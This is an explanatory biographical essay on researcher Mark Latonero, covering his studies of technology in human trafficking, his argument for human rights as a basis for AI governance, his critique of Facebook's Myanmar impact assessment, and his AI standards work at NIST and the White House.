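# Mark Latonero: from research on technology and human rights to US government AI diplomacy

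## Academic training and research on technology and human trafficking, to 2015

Mark Latonero is an American researcher who studied how digital technology affects trafficking victims, refugees and other vulnerable people, and later worked on AI policy for the US government. He earned a doctorate at the University of Southern California (USC) and then held a postdoctoral post at the London School of Economics. From 2010 to about 2015 he led USC's research on technology and human trafficking. He then worked on refugees and AI at Data & Society, a research institute in New York, and in 2018 he argued that international human rights should guide how societies govern AI. He next joined the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement and standards agency, where he worked on its guide to AI risk, published in January 2023. He then took a post at the White House. In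 April 2024 the Commerce Department named him Head of International Engagement at the US AI Safety Institute, a NIST body for testing advanced AI.

Latonero trained in communication at USC's Annenberg School for Communication and Journalism. His doctoral specialty was the social impact of emerging technologies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. By 2011 he was research director of the school's Center on Communication Leadership & Policy. In *Human Trafficking Online* (Latonero, 2011), he described his recent work as covering technology and human rights, and the use of social media in managing emergencies. He had also published in a journal on information systems for crisis response.

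The center's Technology and Human Trafficking Initiative began with a meeting in Washington in June 2010. Geoffrey Cowan, the center's director, convened it at the urging of Alec Ross, Hillary Clinton's innovation adviser at the State Department, and Luis CdeBaca, who ran the department's anti-trafficking office. Latonero and his colleagues then produced four reports, on online advertisements (2011), mobile phones (2012), awareness campaigns in Indonesia (2014) and migrant workers from the Philippines (2015).

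Latonero took the first report's definition of trafficking from the US Trafficking Victims Protection Act of 2000. Under that law, the severe form of sex trafficking requires force, fraud or coercion if the victim is an adult. If the victim is under 18, the commercial sex act is enough, because the law presumes that a minor cannot consent. Labor trafficking means obtaining someone's work by force, fraud or coercion in order to hold them in servitude, debt bondage or slavery. The age rule matters to anyone searching advertisements for trafficking, because the wording or photograph might indicate a person's age but usually won't show coercion.

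### Searching advertisements for victims

In 2010, the American debate about online trafficking was mostly about Craigslist, a classified advertising site. Craigslist closed its US adult section that September after state attorneys general demanded it. Latonero called the episode a missed opportunity. He wanted to know whether the traces traffickers leave online could provide useful information, in real time, to people who could help victims.

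His team first gathered 27 federal cases since 2009 that had ended in a conviction or guilty plea. In all of them the traffickers had advertised victims online, and in four they had also used social media to recruit. Several victims were runaways. Because the researchers had found the cases by searching for words such as "online" and "advertisement", the sample shows how some traffickers used the internet but not how many did. Latonero acknowledged this limit and declined to estimate the number of cases online.

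The team then tried to detect trafficking directly. Campaigners and officials often said that big sporting events draw traffickers, and the attorney general of Texas had called the Super Bowl one of the biggest trafficking events in the country. So the researchers collected about 5,500 advertisements for the Dallas area from the adult section of Backpage, another classified site, over the six weeks up to the Super Bowl there on February 6, 2011. Escort advertisements averaged 129 a day, but there were more than 300 on the day before the game and on the day itself, even though it was a Sunday, normally the quietest day of the week. Many advertisers offered Super Bowl specials, and words such as "visiting" and "vegas" were hints that some of the people advertised had travelled.

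None of this identified a victim. Adults who sell sex by choice would also advertise more when many visitors with money were in town, so the spike is consistent with either trafficking or voluntary sex work. The advertised ages were, if anything, slightly higher than usual that weekend, though nobody could check them. Latonero concluded that the team could not identify signs of sex trafficking "with any degree of confidence" by these methods.

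A search of Twitter had similar results. In one week of June 2011, the researchers found 681 posts containing the word "escort". After they removed irrelevant posts, such as those about police escorts and Ford Escorts, about 315 remained, many of them from a single London agency that kept posting updates. The websites associated with the posts listed the escorts' ages as 18 or over.

For the third attempt, the team worked with computer scientists at USC's Information Sciences Institute and brought in human experts. They wrote a program that copied the text, dates and photographs from Backpage's pages for dozens of cities, and from other sites that the FBI had pointed out. In one week of April 2011, the Los Angeles page alone carried about 5,150 advertisements with 392,567 words, which would take one person about 32 hours to read without a break. The program counted words that might suggest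 youth, nationality or travel, and the researchers could combine these categories to isolate a smaller set of posts. FBI agents who specialised in crimes against children reviewed the results. The researchers meant to feed the agents' judgments back into the software to teach it which posts deserved attention.

A flagged advertisement is not proof of trafficking, partly because its words are poor evidence. "Girl" occurred 14,749 times in about 55,000 Los Angeles posts, roughly once for every four posts, so it narrows the search very little. "Young" occurred only 145 times. Advertisers lie about ages and sometimes use fake or altered photographs. An advertisement also may not reveal whether someone is forcing an adult to sell sex.

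The rarity of victims makes matters worse. The U.S. Attorney's Office in Atlanta told Latonero's team that an investigator might, in theory, have to go through a hundred advertisements to find one case. At that rough rate, the 5,150 Los Angeles advertisements would include about 52 real cases. A filter that caught nine in ten real cases and wrongly flagged one in ten of the other advertisements would flag about 46 real cases and 510 others, so about eleven in twelve flags would be wrong. These accuracy figures are hypothetical; Latonero gave no error rate for the real prototype, which was unfinished when he published.

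One of the 27 cases shows why investigators need to follow up on a flagged advertisement by talking to the person in it. An agent saw a Craigslist advertisement for a woman, thought she looked younger than her stated age of 19, and posed as a client to meet her. She was 18, so the suspicion that she was a minor was legally mistaken. But when they met, she told the agent that a man calling himself a modeling agent had lured her and trafficked her for sex. A court later sentenced him.

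Latonero therefore wanted a "human in the loop", an expert who evaluates the software's results. He recommended that governments fund more research and set up national task forces, that internet companies agree on a code of conduct and forbid trafficking in their terms of service, and that aid groups share information. He set out five principles for anyone building such tools. Victims and survivors should be the ones who ultimately benefit. Government, aid groups and companies should cooperate, and technology firms should take responsibility for what happens on their services. Developers should keep maintaining their tools with the users in mind, and should respect privacy, security and free expression. He also asked for safeguards to stop anyone from using the tools to prosecute minors who were themselves victims, a real possibility in states that still charged them with prostitution.

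### Phone numbers and police interviews

The next year the team asked whether the advertising had spread beyond Backpage and what part mobile phones played in the sex trafficking of American minors. In *The Rise of Mobile and the Diffusion of Technology-Facilitated Trafficking*, Latonero, Musto and colleagues (2012) traced one phone number to escort advertisements on at least eight sites, some with similar photographs but different names. They noted that they were not calling this a case of trafficking.

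They then examined the phone numbers in 18,429 posts from the Los Angeles adult section of one classified site, dating from March to May 2012. The posts contained only 4,753 different numbers. Of these, 2,050 (43 percent) appeared in only one post each, while the 107 most common numbers accounted for a quarter of all the posts. Sometimes the same number appeared beside people of different ages and descriptions, which might mean that one trafficker controlled several victims, but might equally mean an agency or friends who shared a phone.

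At least 80 percent of the phone numbers were mobile. MetroPCS, which sells prepaid service, had 19.1 percent of them, compared with 3.4 percent of the national market. The researchers took this as a sign that prepaid phones, which people could buy without showing identification, deserved attention. The comparison is rough because it sets Los Angeles against the whole country, and a carrier's share can be much higher in one city than nationally. The data also describe people who advertise sex in general, not traffickers specifically.

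The rest of the evidence came from interviews with 15 local and federal law enforcement agents, conducted over 18 weeks in six urban areas. The agents reported that traffickers recruited minors through Facebook and through MocoSpace, a social network built for phones. Phones also held messages and location records that helped to convict traffickers, and the agents called this an "evidentiary gold mine". Many local departments could make little use of it. Some had no equipment for extracting data from phones, and some blocked their own officers from social networks. The agents disagreed about Craigslist. One federal agent missed working with the company because it had answered subpoenas promptly, and the business had since moved to a site that did not respond to him. A police officer thought the closure was right however much it hampered investigators, who could follow the traffickers to the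 next site.

Latonero and colleagues concluded that mobile phones had become central to the trafficking of minors. The interviews support this better than the phone numbers in advertisements do, because nearly any advertisement for a service needs a contact number, and 85 percent of American adults owned a cellphone by then. The researchers warned that the interviews were not generalizable and could not show whether technology increases trafficking. They had also hoped to interview trafficked young people, but aid groups and probation departments were reluctant to allow it because they wanted to protect them.

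They addressed their recommendations mainly to phone carriers. They described Ukraine as a possible model, where customers of three carriers could dial 527 to reach an anti-trafficking helpline that had given more than 73,000 consultations since 2007. They asked for more research before any laws required buyers of prepaid phones to register, because migrant workers and political dissidents also depend on such phones.

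### Prevention in Indonesia, isolation in the Philippines

The last two reports moved away from detection. In *A Multi-Method Communication and Social Media Approach*, Latonero, Murphy and colleagues studied whether awareness campaigns worked on young Indonesians, using as a test case a documentary by MTV EXIT, an anti-trafficking campaign that began at the music channel. USAID, the US foreign aid agency, funded the study with a grant. The team combined an opinion survey with an analysis of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, as the USC Center on Public Diplomacy noted in *Assessing Human Trafficking Messaging* (2016).

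According to the summary on DRG Links, the film had limited effects on viewers' knowledge of trafficking, their sense of vulnerability to it, and their intention to do anything about the risk. Face-to-face discussion worked best. The researchers found plenty of talk about trafficking on social media but no sign that activists were using Twitter to organize a campaign. They advised testing such material on its intended audience before releasing it.

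Indonesians' discussion of trafficking on Twitter also differed somewhat from what American debates would suggest. Latonero, Wex and colleagues (2015) reported in *Technology and Labor Trafficking in a Network Society* that labor trafficking and the abuse of domestic workers made up 49 percent of the discussion and sex trafficking 45 percent. These figures measure public attention rather than how common either crime is.

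The methods used in 2011 had not worked for labor trafficking, because sex traffickers have to hint at what they are selling, while labor traffickers post what look like ordinary jobs and workers discover the deception only when they arrive. For the 2015 report, which the foundation Humanity United funded, the team therefore asked more broadly how phones, social media and the internet help traffickers and how they might help workers. The researchers held 46 meetings with officials, international bodies, aid groups, businesses and survivors. Twenty-four of the meetings were in the Philippines, where three researchers spent about two and a half weeks in December 2014. Roughly a tenth of Filipinos work abroad, and the money they send home equals about 10 percent of the country's GDP.

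One survivor had applied for domestic work in the Middle East through a recruiter recommended by a friend. As she was leaving, the recruiter told her the plans had changed. She spent more than a week on a boat to Malaysia, where police stopped the van she was in and put her in prison. She had smuggled in her phone and made one last call to the friend, who passed on the message. The Philippine government intervened, and she went home after a month.

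Latonero and colleagues concluded from accounts like this one that isolation from phones and social networks is both a risk factor for labor trafficking and a sign of it. An employer who confiscates a phone cuts the worker off from family, advice and help. Earlier, during recruitment, the recruiter knows what the job is and the applicant doesn't. The Philippine government already published the status of every recruitment agency online, including banned ones, and in 2014 it launched an app for checking them, but access to this information did not guarantee that applicants could use it. Licensed agencies sometimes used unlicensed go-betweens in poor and rural areas, often trusted neighbors, who charged prohibited fees.

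The idea about isolation is plausible, and an inspector could act on it, but the evidence is thin. Only three of the 46 meetings were with survivors (two of those were focus groups), and the team had no comparison group of migrants who had lost their phones and come to no harm. The researchers called the study exploratory and did not evaluate any of the tools they described. They recommended that governments write free access to communications into the rules on migrant labor, that companies develop ways to monitor their suppliers, and that aid groups measure whether existing tools work.

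### Thin data and the harms of monitoring

One complaint about this field was that nobody had good numbers. Latonero noted that estimates of the world's trafficking victims ranged from about 12 million to 27 million. In 2010 the State Department called labor trafficking the main form in the United States, but a year later the Justice Department classified 82 percent of 2,515 suspected cases as sex trafficking. A study that counted juvenile prostitutes by looking for young-looking women in online pictures was used in testimony before Congress, despite public criticism of its method. Microsoft researchers cited by Latonero and colleagues found that policy rested on "intuition, speculation, and extrapolation from highly publicized incidents". They could not say whether technology had increased the number of victims or helped police catch more traffickers.

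The other complaint concerns people who are falsely matched. The Opportunity Agenda, in *Sex Workers Rights, Workers Rights, & Human Trafficking* (2016), wrote that the anti-trafficking movement had often failed to acknowledge the views of sex workers and other vulnerable groups. A false match can lead police to an adult who sells sex by choice, or to a migrant without papers, who has good reason to fear them.

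Latonero and his co-authors anticipated much of this. In 2011 he warned that a leaked map of possible victims could expose them to greater harm, and that facial recognition, which the team was then developing, could produce false positives. The 2012 team said it did not mean to conflate trafficking with consensual adult prostitution. In 2015 Latonero and colleagues repeated a concern from earlier research that anti-trafficking technology gives the state more power to watch groups it already watches closely, and added that employers can use the same devices to control workers.

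The objection still applies to the earlier work, especially the 2011 prototype. Its expert reviewers were FBI agents, and everyone interviewed for the original 2012 research worked in law enforcement. Under the principles, developers should reduce false positives, but the principles don't specify how many would be too many or who should decide. Much less of the objection applies to a phone that a migrant keeps. More of it applies to supplier monitoring and hotline databases, which also gather information about workers. In 2015 the team listed the ethics of collecting data on migrants among the questions that researchers had yet to answer.

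## Human rights as a guide for AI: research and advocacy, 2015 to 2022

Latonero's last trafficking report had left open how researchers should handle data about migrants. As a senior researcher at Data & Society, he took up the same problem for refugees, and then for anyone whose life an AI system affects. By August 2019 he led the institute's work on human rights and its "AI on the Ground" initiative. He was also a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard Kennedy School's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy (Harvard Kennedy School, 2019), a position he held for 2019–2020.

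According to Data & Society's *Mark Latonero*, he also served as an innovation consultant to the UN's human rights office and did field research in more than 12 countries, including Bangladesh, Greece, Haiti and Serbia. His funders included UNICEF, Microsoft and the Open Society Foundations. OECD's *Mark Latonero* also lists a post as senior policy advisor at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings technology companies together with academics and campaigners.

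### The 2018 report

International human rights law consists mainly of treaties between governments. The Universal Declaration of 1948 sets out the rights, and two later covenants, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights, make most of them binding. Other treaties protect particular groups, such as children and people with disabilities. Generally only states can join these treaties. The United States has ratified the covenant on civil and political rights but not the other.

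The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights cover companies' responsibilities. John Ruggie, whom UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had appointed to study the problem, published them in 2011. Under the principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by businesses, companies have a responsibility to respect rights, and victims should have access to a remedy. A company should study its effects on human rights and act on what it finds. The principles are not a treaty, and a company does not break international law merely by ignoring them.

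In April 2018, Latonero held a two-day workshop on AI and human rights at Data & Society. People from technology companies, governments, universities, campaign groups and international organizations attended. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (van Veen and Cath, 2018), the central question was why human rights are relevant to the debate on AI at all. Latonero published his answer that October in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Latonero, 2018).

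The core argument is that if AI is to serve the common good, its makers and users must at least avoid harming fundamental human values. International human rights are a "robust and global formulation" of those values, so AI should at least respect human rights. The conclusion depends mainly on the second premise, since someone could accept the first and still prefer another list of values, such as a company's own code of ethics.

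Google published its AI principles in June 2018, and many critics took them for a response to the protests over its work on Project Maven, a US military program that used AI to analyze drone imagery. *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance* (Su, 2022) cites an inventory that held 167 statements of AI ethics and governance by April 2020. A company can rewrite its own principles or decide for itself what "fairness" means, but it cannot amend a treaty. Latonero argued that human rights apply to every person, whatever their country or jurisdiction, and that they give developers legal guidance as well as an ideal to aim for. Institutions already monitor these rights, including the UN's special rapporteurs, independent experts who investigate particular rights or countries.

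He reviewed recent controversies over AI in five areas: nondiscrimination, equality, political participation, privacy and freedom of expression. A single system can involve several of these areas at once. American courts, for example, use algorithms to help decide on bail and sentences. If such a program overestimates the risk from one ethnic group, it raises concerns about equality and nondiscrimination, and its use of personal records raises concerns about privacy.

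A statistician can measure how often a program makes mistakes about each group, but deciding whether a gap between groups is wrong takes a standard from outside statistics. Human rights law offers a way to judge when a bias becomes unlawful discrimination, a point that Latonero took from other legal scholars in a later paper. Rights can also give designers a goal. Latonero's example in the 2018 report was disability. Developers who think early about how a system might harm people with disabilities can build one that supports their rights instead.

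In the report, Latonero recommended that companies keep in touch with local civil society groups and researchers, especially in places where human rights are already at risk, and carry out human rights impact assessments throughout the life of an AI system. Governments should write their duty to protect rights into national AI policies and "possible regulations", and press for the same at the UN. UN investigators should publicize the harms AI causes, and UN officials should check whether existing means of monitoring and redress are adequate. He asked social scientists to study how AI affects people's rights in practice, and legal scholars to work out what should happen when two rights conflict.

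Latonero wrote that human rights cannot address every present and unforeseen concern about AI, but that they cover "an important class of risks and harms". This limited claim makes the report easier to defend, because it only has to show that respect for rights is necessary. It also leaves out some large questions. For instance, an AI system that put many people out of work might not violate anyone's right to privacy, equality or free expression.

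### Aid and surveillance

Refugees were a hard case for this view, because the organizations that collected their data were trying to help them. Latonero worked with the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative to survey people at a Syrian refugee camp in Greece about mobile phones, mental health and privacy. The combination follows from the trafficking research, in which a phone could be a migrant's only way to call for help and could also let others watch them.

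In July 2019 Latonero wrote an opinion article for *The New York Times*, "Stop Surveillance Humanitarianism". "Surveillance humanitarianism" refers to aid work that collects so much data on the people it helps that it may endanger them. He argued that technology can often do more harm than good in humanitarian situations, according to the summary in Data & Society's *Library*.

The dispute over food aid in Yemen that year shows what was at stake. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food agency, uses a digital platform called SCOPE to register people and manage their aid. SCOPE covers more than 50 million people worldwide, according to PRIO's *Humanitarian Biometrics in Yemen*. The WFP had registered more than 1.6 million people in the government-controlled south of Yemen, but the Houthi authorities in the north were slow to accept the system, which records biometric data such as fingerprints.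 The WFP suspended part of its food aid over the disagreement and said this would affect 850,000 people, according to Devex's *Biometrics disagreement leads to food aid suspension in Yemen*. Nutrition programs for malnourished children and for pregnant and nursing mothers continued.

The WFP had a serious reason to want the data. It had to distribute food through partner organizations and could see little of what happened along the way, which gave the warring factions many chances to divert the food. A fingerprint check can confirm that the person on the list collected the ration, but not whether an armed group took it from them on the way home. People who need the ration also can't realistically refuse the scan, and they can't change their fingerprints if the database leaks.

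Similar doubts arose in Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh, where nearly a million Rohingya refugees from Myanmar depend on digital systems to receive aid. Monash Lens' *Rethinking digital humanitarianism*, which draws on fieldwork there, questions who owns the data and how much choice people in a crisis have about handing it over. The Rohingya have particular reason to worry because, in the years before the army drove them out, Myanmar's government made them register as "foreigners", which helped strip them of legal protection.

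But aid recipients often experience registration differently from how scholars of surveillance describe it, as Keren Weitzberg and colleagues point out in an abstract reproduced by The Living Library. Aid organizations tend to regard digital identification as a form of recognition, and for a person with no papers it may well be one. This is a reason not to reject biometrics in aid outright, but a much weaker reason not to ask who controls the records and whether people who refuse the scan can still get food.

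In November 2019 Latonero extended the argument to AI in a *Wired* article about how "AI for good" projects go wrong despite the best intentions.

### Facebook in Myanmar

One case study at the 2018 workshop covered Facebook and hate speech in Myanmar. Latonero returned to it in 2021, after interviewing civil society groups in the country. In *Human Rights Impact Assessments for AI* (Latonero and Agarwal, 2021), he and the human rights lawyer Aaina Agarwal asked whether the kind of assessment he had recommended in 2018 works for AI or lets companies hide behind a show of diligence.

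A human rights impact assessment is a structured study of how a product or project affects people's rights, done to find and reduce harm. Assessors compare what they find with the rights in international law. Businesses such as clothing makers and mining companies had used the method for decades, and technology companies were starting to use it. Microsoft had assessed its AI products, and Google's chief executive had called such assessments one of the company's tools for putting its AI principles into practice.

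Before Myanmar's military began to loosen its control of the government, about 1 percent of the population used the internet. By 2015, after the country had opened its telephone market, 56 percent had mobile access, and for most of these new users Facebook was the internet and the main source of news. Military and government officials and some prominent Buddhist monks used it to spread invented stories about the Rohingya, a Muslim minority whom the state had long denied citizenship. The government posted photographs of dead children and falsely blamed the Rohingya. More than 650,000 Rohingya fled the country after soldiers burned their villages and carried out widespread killing and rape. In 2018 UN investigators recommended prosecuting the military for genocide and cited many Facebook posts in their report.

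Facebook commissioned an assessment from BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a nonprofit that specializes in companies' human rights practices. According to BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), BSR did the work from May to September 2018, and Facebook paid for it but BSR kept editorial control. Facebook (2018) published the findings that November.

Latonero and Agarwal found two serious gaps in BSR's assessment. It did not discuss News Feed, which selects and orders the posts each user sees. News Feed gives priority to posts likely to get likes, comments and shares, because holding users' attention helps Facebook sell advertising. A shocking lie about the Rohingya could therefore reach more people than a dull correction. The assessment also left out the state's decades of abuses against the Rohingya, although under the Guiding Principles companies should deal with the most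 severe harms first.

These gaps affected BSR's verdict on Facebook. The Guiding Principles distinguish between harm that a company causes, harm it contributes to, and harm it is only linked to through a business relationship, and what the company must do to remedy the harm depends on which applies. BSR concluded that Facebook had neither caused nor contributed to human rights harms in Myanmar. To address discrimination, it advised Facebook to enforce the site's rules, make them better known and teach people digital skills. Latonero and Agarwal thought this blamed the people of Myanmar for misusing the product, when Facebook should have adapted the product to Myanmar. Ruggie, who had written the Guiding Principles, argued in November 2018 that a company that persistently refuses to change has to be described as contributing to the harm.

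An independent reading in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, supports part of this. It found that BSR had stressed the positive side of Facebook's role and somewhat played down its responsibility. Latonero and Agarwal write that Facebook ordered the assessment after the UN had found genocide, but BSR began in May 2018 and the UN investigators' detailed findings are dated September 17. The timing is a partial excuse at best, because the investigators had already reported "concrete and overwhelming" evidence of abuses against the Rohingya in March, as Data & Society's *Social Media, Artificial Intelligence, and Hate Speech in Myanmar* (2018) recorded at the time.

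Latonero and Agarwal showed that BSR failed to examine News Feed as a plausible cause of harm, which is enough to fault its assessment. They did not measure how much of the violence News Feed caused. The UN investigators had asked for an independent inquiry into how far messages on Facebook led to violence.

Latonero and Agarwal's main proposal was a "baseline" assessment before a company enters a country. In Myanmar it would have turned up the persecution of the Rohingya, the laws that officials used to silence critics and the lack of a free press, and would have marked the country as a "hot spot". But civil society leaders from Myanmar did warn Facebook. Between 2015 and 2017, they traveled several times to its headquarters in California and compared what they were seeing with the radio broadcasts that incited killings in Rwanda. In an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg in April 2018, they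 linked messages on the platform to at least three violent incidents. By Latonero and Agarwal's own account, Facebook had the information for years and did too little with it. A baseline study would have given the company the same warning earlier and more formally, but it's hard to be confident that Facebook would have acted on it.

This may be why the 2021 paper relies less on goodwill than the 2018 report did. Latonero and Agarwal wanted assessors to repeat their work throughout a product's life and to study the algorithm, the business model and the local society together, with outside experts' help. They also wanted legislation to back the assessments, and thought a mix of voluntary and mandatory measures might be necessary. They considered discrimination by algorithms one of the most important harms to look for, but acknowledged that nobody yet had a settled method for detecting it.

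Later events support the case for repeated assessment. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar*, published after the 2021 military coup, still describes a high-risk environment and suggests that changes in global policy may have reduced protection there. A study from 2018 could not have covered the coup or those changes.

### Objections

Engineers often find human rights too abstract to use. A programmer can't tell from a right to equality whether a lending model should approve the same share of applicants from each group or make the same share of mistakes about each, and often the model can't do both. Latonero conceded in 2018 that human rights principles "were not written as technical specifications", and asked lawyers, social scientists and engineers to translate them together, but he didn't say how. In 2022 Su, a legal scholar at the University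 of Toronto, found that, with a few exceptions, it was still unclear what a human rights approach looks like in practice. The Myanmar paper made some progress, because an assessor can investigate "what does News Feed promote, and whom could that hurt?", though the paper is still more useful to assessors than to programmers.

Rights can also conflict. Removing hateful posts protects people's safety but restricts speech, a problem BSR emphasized in Myanmar. Latonero and Agarwal replied that human rights law limits which trade-offs are acceptable. A content moderator must still choose among the acceptable ones.

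The other common complaint is that the treaties bind states, while private companies build most AI. Latonero and Agarwal answered that companies also have obligations under parts of the human rights system, mainly citing the Guiding Principles. But the UN's investigation of Myanmar shows how much weaker those obligations are than a state's. The investigators recommended prosecution for the military, but impact assessments for Facebook before it entered new markets. Facebook has since begun giving data to the UN body that gathers evidence of crimes in Myanmar, which may help convict soldiers. In *Clarifying Human Rights Standards Through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, the law professor Lane found that new AI rules and guidelines had made human rights law somewhat clearer, but that the responsibilities of private AI developers still badly needed clarification.

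Enforcement against states is uneven as well, and Su doubted that better enforcement would be enough. Human rights law has done little about the gap between rich and poor, and AI may widen that gap. Su also warned of cooptation, in which a company learns to satisfy the indicators that monitors use and everyone then mistakes good scores for respect for rights. Latonero and Agarwal similarly wrote that a weak assessment risks becoming a "shield" for the company that ordered it, and they used the BSR study as their example.

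Su nevertheless kept a place for human rights law. It can give authoritative definitions of disputed words such as "fairness", and common international standards make it harder for companies to move their work to whichever country has the loosest rules. Chatham House, a London research institute, goes further and argues that human rights should be the foundation of AI governance. Its main reason, which is close to Latonero's, is that governments have already agreed on these rights and decades of interpretation have clarified what they require. This is a good reason not to start again with a new set of ethical principles, which would be just as abstract and would have no body of past decisions behind it, although agreement on rights does not make companies comply.

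Legislation can do that, and there is now more of it. In 2024 the European Union adopted its AI Act, which places legal duties directly on companies, and the Council of Europe adopted a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The UN General Assembly agreed by consensus that AI affects human rights. The campaign group Access Now wrote in *UN Global Digital Compact* that the question was not settled, though a casual observer might now think it was. By February 2025, according to the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems* (2025), policymakers were increasingly considering AI in terms of human rights. The lab's list of concerns had grown well beyond the five areas of 2018 to include large language models, AI in physical machines, and environmental damage.

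## AI risk and standards policy at NIST and the White House, 2022 to 2025

Around 2022, NIST hired Latonero as its senior policy advisor for AI. He had been a senior consultant in the UN Secretary-General's executive office, where he worked on guidance for human rights due diligence, which means checking whether an organization's use of a digital technology could violate people's rights. At NIST, he was to coordinate with foreign policymakers and standards organizations and advise on AI's risks, according to FedScoop's *NIST adds senior policy advisor for artificial intelligence*. Latonero wrote on LinkedIn that engaging with "social+technical experts along with diverse stakeholders" would be central to the work.

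NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework on January 26, 2023. The following week, Latonero went on loan from NIST to the White House as deputy director of the National AI Initiative Office, which coordinates federal work on AI. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quoted him describing the job as "advancing policy to address the socio-technical implications of emerging technologies". A sociotechnical approach considers a technology together with the people and institutions that build it, use it or are affected by it, much as the Myanmar paper had done with Facebook's News Feed. Latonero also belonged to the OECD's working party on AI governance, and the OECD listed him in its expert group on AI incidents.

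These LinkedIn posts are among his few public statements in office. They show whom he wanted to consult but not which policies he favored.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress ordered NIST to develop the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST describes it as voluntary, "rights-preserving" and usable in any sector. Latonero wrote that he had worked on it with NIST's Trustworthy and Responsible AI team, but did not say what he contributed.

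NIST organized the framework around four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a company wants to buy software that ranks job applicants. Under "govern", it decides who is accountable for the software and who can overrule it. Under "map", it works out what the software is for and whom it could hurt, such as people whose illness left a gap in their careers. Under "measure", it tests how often the software wrongly rejects applicants from different groups. Under "manage", it decides whether to fix the software, restrict its use or not buy it. "Govern" applies across the whole organization at every stage, and the company should repeat the other three functions as the software or its use changes.

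NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) groups harms into three broad kinds, which are harm to people, to organizations, and to wider systems such as supply chains or the environment. Harm to people includes discrimination against a group and damage to democratic participation or to someone's civil liberties, rights, safety or economic opportunity. A company following the framework therefore has to consider more than its own lawsuits and lost sales.

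Managing risks still differs from protecting rights. NIST measures a risk by how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be, and it leaves each organization to decide how much risk to accept. Human rights law prohibits discrimination even when it is rare. The company in the example could go through all four functions, find that the software treats sick applicants unfairly, and buy it anyway. It might then break employment law, but NIST could not penalize it, because the framework is voluntary. NIST recommends that people affected by a system be able to report problems and appeal, but the rejected applicant cannot enforce this recommendation. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) keeps the framework's structure but tries to make questions of justice and the demand for remedies clearer.

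By July 2024 the State Department had written a "Risk Management Profile for AI and Human Rights" with NIST and USAID, to show organizations how to use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework with international human rights law. The profile brought the framework closer to the human rights-based approach of Latonero's 2018 report, but the framework remained voluntary.

### The 2023 executive order

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI. Its best-known provision required companies training the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Biden also told agencies to promote AI safety principles with other countries, "including our competitors", and to lead international discussions so that AI would benefit the whole world instead of worsening inequities or threatening human rights.

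The State Department was to lead the diplomacy and, with USAID, write a handbook for applying NIST's framework abroad, taking into account conditions in other countries, including human rights. The Commerce Department, NIST's parent, had 270 days to produce a plan for "global engagement" on AI standards and another 180 days to report to the president on what the government had done to carry it out. Latonero joined the White House in the year of the order, but that is not evidence that he helped write it.

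NIST published the plan on July 26, 2024, 270 days after Biden's order. The follow-up report was therefore due on January 22, 2025, but President Trump revoked the order on January 20. Republicans had promised to repeal it in their 2024 platform, saying that it hindered innovation and imposed "radical left-wing ideas" (The National, 2026). On January 23, Trump signed an order that made "global AI dominance" US policy and called for further revocations of guidance issued under Biden's order, according to Briefing Papers' *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment* (2025).

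NIST had published the AI Risk Management Framework under an act of Congress nine months before Biden's order, so the revocation did not affect the framework's legal basis. The standards plan was more vulnerable to the revocation because NIST had written it to carry out the order.

### The plan for technical standards

The only publications that NIST lists under Latonero's name are the two editions of *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards*. NIST credits the first edition (2024) to Jesse Dunietz, Elham Tabassi, Latonero and Kamie Roberts. No passage can safely be treated as Latonero's own opinion, because the plan is an official Commerce Department document written in coordination with the State Department and other agencies. NIST also drew on more than 65 early comments, held listening sessions, and revised its April 2024 draft in response to 57 more comments.

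A technical standard is an agreed specification or procedure, usually voluntary, that lets different makers and countries do something the same way. Governments care about standards partly because a company that can test its product once, by a method every country accepts, can sell it abroad more cheaply. An earlier NIST study put the economic impact of a single data encryption standard at $250 billion over 20 years.

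Standards also fill in the details of laws. The EU's AI Act sets general requirements, and the European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write the specifications. These "harmonized" standards are voluntary, but authorities presume that a company following them complies with the corresponding parts of the law. The EU's highest court ruled in 2016 that such standards form part of EU law. American developers that want European customers therefore have good reason to care what the standards contain, but outsiders sometimes have limited access to the committees that write them. This helps explain why NIST wanted countries to prefer international standards to regional ones.

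In the United States, private organizations usually write standards, and federal employees are only some of the participants. NIST wanted to keep this model for AI. Its role is to do the underlying research, take part in committees and coordinate federal agencies.

AI standards mostly define terms, set out how organizations should govern AI systems, and give people comparable ways of testing them. This differs somewhat from the job of telephone standards, since telephones cannot connect unless their makers agree on a signal, while AI systems often work without a shared interface. Testing was the weakest of the three areas. By June 2024, the main international committee on AI standards had published 28 documents, three of them about measurement, and had another 33 in progress, four of them about measurement. None covered how to monitor the effects of deployed AI systems on society.

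NIST sorted the topics that need standards into three tiers, using its own qualitative judgment of need, urgency and scientific readiness.

The first tier, "urgently needed and ready for standardization", has eight topics:

- terminology
- methods for testing AI systems
- records of where digital content came from
- risk management
- security and privacy
- the information that developers and users give each other
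- the handling of training data
- plans for responding to incidents

NIST put a topic in this tier if even one part of it was ready for a standard. Metadata that records an image's origin might be mature enough, for instance, but watermarks and software that detects synthetic images needed more study. By 2024, researchers had done much of the groundwork on testing for bias, but less on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and on measuring effects on people in realistic settings. Measuring those effects is close to what Latonero and Agarwal had wanted assessors to do in Myanmar.

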